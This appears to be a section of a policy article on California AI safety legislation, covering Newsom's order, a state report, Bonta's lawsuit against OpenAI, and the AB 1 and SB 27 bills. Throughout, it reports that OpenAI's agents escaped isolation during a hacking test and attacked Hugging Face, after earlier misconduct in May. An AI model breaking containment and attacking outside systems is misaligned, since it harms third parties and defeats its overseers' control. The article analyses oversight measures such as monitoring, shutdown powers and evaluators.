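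California now has a plan to supply qualified assessors for frontier models, but neither law appears to require OpenAI or its competitors to use them. The new rules cover audits of duties created by other laws, and SB 53 does not require audits. The child-safety audits in SB 1119 may be among the first covered. Nine days after signing the laws, Newsom asked for recommendations on how to make outside evaluation compulsory.

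The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, opposed both bills. It argued that California was building its own auditing system while national and international standards were still being developed, which could further fragment AI rules. OpenAI had made nearly the same argument against SB 53 a year earlier. Now it took the opposite position, with Lehane writing that California could "help establish the rules of the road" for a national system.

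### Newsom's order and the November reports

Newsom's order of September 18 revived several ideas from SB 1047, the bill he had vetoed in 2024. He asked state agencies how California could require wider incident reporting, outside safety evaluators at AI companies, independent verification of the safety frameworks that SB 53 makes those companies publish, and a "kill switch" for dangerous models. He gave the agencies until November 16 and also ordered them to speed up work on SB 813 and AB 1405. According to Kuang, he was considering a special session of the legislature.

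The Government Operations Agency published its report on November 18. Four outside experts advised on it, among them Gillian Hadfield, a Johns Hopkins professor who studies how to regulate AI, and Alondra Nelson, a former acting head of the White House science office. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarizes the main recommendations:

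- The state should set baseline safety standards, and all AI companies should have to follow them.
- Independent testers should check models throughout training, development and deployment.
- Companies should have to report more kinds of safety incident.
- Companies should have a verified way to shut their models down, and the state should be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.
- The state should have the power to cap the development and use of recursive self-improvement.

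The first recommendation would end SB 53's basic arrangement, in which large developers write their own safety rules and the state enforces them. It would also cover many more companies than the "handful of well-resourced laboratories" that Lehane wanted federal rules to cover. Newsom has been fairly consistent on this point, since he vetoed SB 1047 partly because it applied only to the largest models, and baseline standards for every company would answer that objection. But he has changed his mind about shutdown powers, because SB 1047 would also have required developers to be able to turn a model off completely.

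Testing throughout training is the recommendation closest to OpenAI's request. Both would apply safety rules to a model before its release. But OpenAI wanted developers to do the monitoring, while the agency wants independent testers involved at every stage.

Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so his successor will decide what happens to the recommendations. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reported that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra had promised to move quickly on legislation. That promise leaves him free to accept only some of the recommendations.

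The Carnegie Endowment had published its own study eight days before the state's report. Scott Singer, Ziosi and their co-writers were more cautious than the agency and wrote mostly about how to make SB 53 work. They called for better information about serious incidents and more capacity for independent evaluation. They also pointed to practical decisions the state still had to make, such as how detailed the companies' frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports by urgency. Sorting matters more if California widens the reporting rule, because Cal OES would have to find the serious cases among many minor ones.

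They thought SB 53 "will not, and should not, be the final chapter", but they saw it mainly as a way to gather evidence for later laws. The agency has in effect decided the evidence is already good enough to act on. One of the study's writers has since moved to Cal OES, another to Anthropic, and a member of its advisory group to OpenAI.

### The lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack

White reported on December 8, in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*, that Bonta had recently sued OpenAI without waiting for a new law. The suit claims that OpenAI did not adequately secure and monitor its models during testing and that this led its agents to hack Hugging Face.

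Bonta's claim, as White describes it, is about how OpenAI ran its tests, not what it told the state afterward. It therefore does not contradict the state's earlier position that SB 53 did not require a report of the incident. At a press conference on December 7, Bonta argued more generally that existing laws apply to AI even though the technology is new.

In August, OpenAI asked California to require monitoring during training and evaluation, along with stronger cybersecurity. Bonta's suit accuses the company of failing at both before any such rule existed. OpenAI could argue that it asked for a new rule because the old law did not contain one. Bonta could answer that the request shows the company knew what reasonable care required. But OpenAI made the request after the attack, and a company does not admit earlier negligence by improving its practices after an accident. A court has yet to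 decide whether any existing law required OpenAI to do more.

### What AB 1 would change

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, introduced AB 1 on December 7. It would turn SB 53 into the AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act, or ASSURE Act. Encode, the group OpenAI subpoenaed during the fight over SB 53, is again a sponsor, along with the Secure AI Project. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *RTFB* that the Assembly's speaker, Robert Rivas, is a co-author and that Bonta's department is a formal co-sponsor, a role it accepts only a handful of times a year.

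**Coverage.** AB 1 would lower SB 53's computing threshold for a frontier model from 10^26 operations to 10^25, according to Mowshowitz. It would also define a large developer by annual spending of more than $100 million on frontier AI research and development, instead of annual revenue of more than $500 million.

The spending test would close a loophole. A new laboratory that spends $2 billion a year on research but sells nothing would be a large developer under AB 1, but is not one under SB 53, however powerful its models are. The change would add to the burden on some young companies, as Darren Kimura feared when he criticized OpenAI's request in August. But a company that spends $100 million a year on frontier research can probably afford some safety staff, and its models can be dangerous before it has any customers.

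**Incident reports.** According to Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's summary of the bill, *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), it would cover loss-of-control incidents like those of the summer of 2026. Developers would have to report a critical safety incident to the government within 24 hours, instead of the 15 days allowed under SB 53. If lives were at imminent risk, they would have to tell an authority within one hour, instead of the current 24.

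In July 2026, the shorter deadline would have made little difference to when the public learned of the attack. OpenAI announced it on July 21, a day after a report would have been due. The bigger gain is that the company would have been required to report it.

The rule might have helped much more in the spring. One OpenAI team noticed some of the agents' misconduct in late May, and under the rule the state could have heard about the problem some six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. That would have required the final definition of an incident to cover a model that escapes isolation without attacking anyone, and the team to recognize that it had seen such an incident.

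A 24-hour deadline can also produce incomplete or inaccurate reports. OpenAI took more than a month to publish a full account of the attack. A report written on the first day would have left out most of what mattered and might have contained mistakes. Such flaws are acceptable if officials treat the first report as an early warning and ask for updates, but less so if companies face penalties for every early error.

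**Risk assessments.** AB 1 would require developers to assess a frontier model for catastrophic risk before using it internally, as well as before releasing it. SB 53 requires large developers to send summaries of any assessments of internal use to the state, but does not require them to finish an assessment before that use begins. According to Mowshowitz, AB 1 would also require developers to consider recursive self-improvement as a catastrophic risk.

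Requiring earlier assessments would not necessarily have prevented the July attack, because it would not make the tests themselves safe. OpenAI's agents broke out while the company was measuring how well they could hack, which is the kind of test these assessments rely on.

**Embedded evaluators.** The state would assign independent evaluators to work inside large frontier developers, which may be the most important part of the bill. In Illinois, a developer hires its own annual auditor, who has a reason to keep the client happy. State evaluators would depend less on the company's goodwill, and because they would be there all year, they could notice problems that an annual visit would miss. An evaluator at OpenAI in June might have asked why the company was not running its monitoring system on its hacking test.

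The difficulty is finding qualified evaluators. They would need to understand frontier models well enough to challenge the staff who build them, and many people with that knowledge already work for AI companies. California's registry of AI auditors might not open until 2029. Evaluators would also see trade secrets and unreleased models, so a careless or dishonest evaluator could do a lot of damage.

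**Emergency orders.** California could give Cal OES the power, which it lacks under SB 53, to issue emergency orders to contain a critical safety incident or make a company disclose information about one. OpenAI stopped its tests on its own in July, so an order to stop might have added nothing. An order to disclose could have been useful, because the company did not publish its account of the May and June warning signs until late August. A containment order could also do harm if officials misjudged the danger and shut down a model that hospitals or other businesses depended on.

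AB 1 would also strengthen whistleblower protections. It looks likely to pass, but it could still change a great deal, as SB 53 did. Mowshowitz, who strongly endorses the bill, expects legislators to fix some technical problems. The session's main work begins on January 4, 2027. AB 1 would take effect no earlier than January 1, 2028, unless legislators pass it as an urgency measure, which takes a two-thirds vote.

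### AB 1 and OpenAI's request

Bauer-Kahan's bill and OpenAI's proposals respond to the same incident but overlap little. The table compares OpenAI's public wording with Bauer-Kahan's and Mowshowitz's descriptions of AB 1.

| | OpenAI's request, August and September 2026 | AB 1 as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Developers monitor models during training and evaluation for serious incidents | Not among the main provisions |
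| Cybersecurity | Stronger protection throughout development, including against the models themselves | Not among the main provisions |
| Notice to victims | Prompt written notice to organizations that a model breaks into | Not among the main provisions, though the state could order disclosure |
| Reports to the state | No known change | More kinds of incident, within 24 hours, or one hour if lives are at imminent risk |
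| Risk assessment | No known change | Before internal use and before release |
| Outside checks | None | State-assigned evaluators inside large developers |
| Emergency powers | None | Cal OES can order a company to contain an incident or disclose information |
| Companies covered | Developers of frontier models | More developers than under SB 53, with the strictest duties for those spending over $100 million a year on frontier research |

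OpenAI asked for rules requiring developers to watch their models, secure their systems and tell the victims. AB 1 instead deals mostly with what outsiders can see and do. A company could meet all of OpenAI's requests without any official or independent evaluator looking at its records.

The two would work better together. Evaluators could check whether a company's monitoring works, which would address the main weakness of OpenAI's proposal. Monitoring would make the 24-hour deadline more useful, since a company can't report an attack it hasn't noticed. OpenAI's notice rule would also fill a gap in AB 1, because a company could report an attack confidentially to the state without the victim learning whose models were responsible.

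OpenAI's monitoring rule is also better suited than AB 1's risk assessments to preventing another attack like July's, because it would apply while a company is testing a model. Legislators who want to prevent one have good reason to add the rule.

### SB 27

State senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, on the same day as AB 1. SB 27 would limit the share of their computing power that frontier developers can use for AI research and development. White reported that developers would also have to publish monthly figures on how they divide computing between safety research and making their models more capable. Mowshowitz, who endorses this bill too, calls it "a lot more aggressive" than AB 1 and thinks it could seriously slow AI progress.

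### OpenAI's position on the new bills

OpenAI does not appear to have taken an official position on AB 1 or SB 27 by December 8, the day after they were introduced. That means little, since companies often wait for a committee hearing before declaring support or opposition.

Some people at OpenAI responded at once on X, in posts that Mowshowitz collected. Jason Wolfe supported both bills, based on what he had heard about them, and argued against holding out for perfect ones. Leo Gao was "very excited". Roon, a pseudonymous poster long known as an OpenAI employee, thought AB 1 seemed good but had doubts about SB 27 because he worried about basing a limit on a share of a company's computing power.

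These are personal views, and OpenAI's employees have disagreed with its lobbying before. In 2025, Joshua Achiam publicly criticized the subpoenas to Encode, while Jason Kwon defended them for the company. The posts still make it harder for OpenAI to claim that the bills are unworkable, since some of the staff who would have to work under them support them.

OpenAI's earlier statements are mixed on whether it would support AB 1. In September, Lehane promised to support serious proposals "even when they are not exactly what we would have designed", and wrote that states should "raise the bar" until Congress acts. By that standard, OpenAI should like much of AB 1. It has also accepted that developers should show that their safeguards work, which is hard to do without someone outside the company to judge.

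But AB 1 contains the kind of rule OpenAI resisted most recently, in August, when it objected to the Massachusetts senate's plan for frequent evaluations by outside experts. AB 1's evaluators would be more intrusive, because they would work inside the company all year. OpenAI would prefer the federal government to require such assessments, but Lehane accepted that California could help to build a national system as long as the federal government did not act. California has started to do this with SB 813 and AB 1405, both of which OpenAI endorsed. If OpenAI opposes the evaluators in AB 1, it would have to explain why those laws are not a good enough basis for them.
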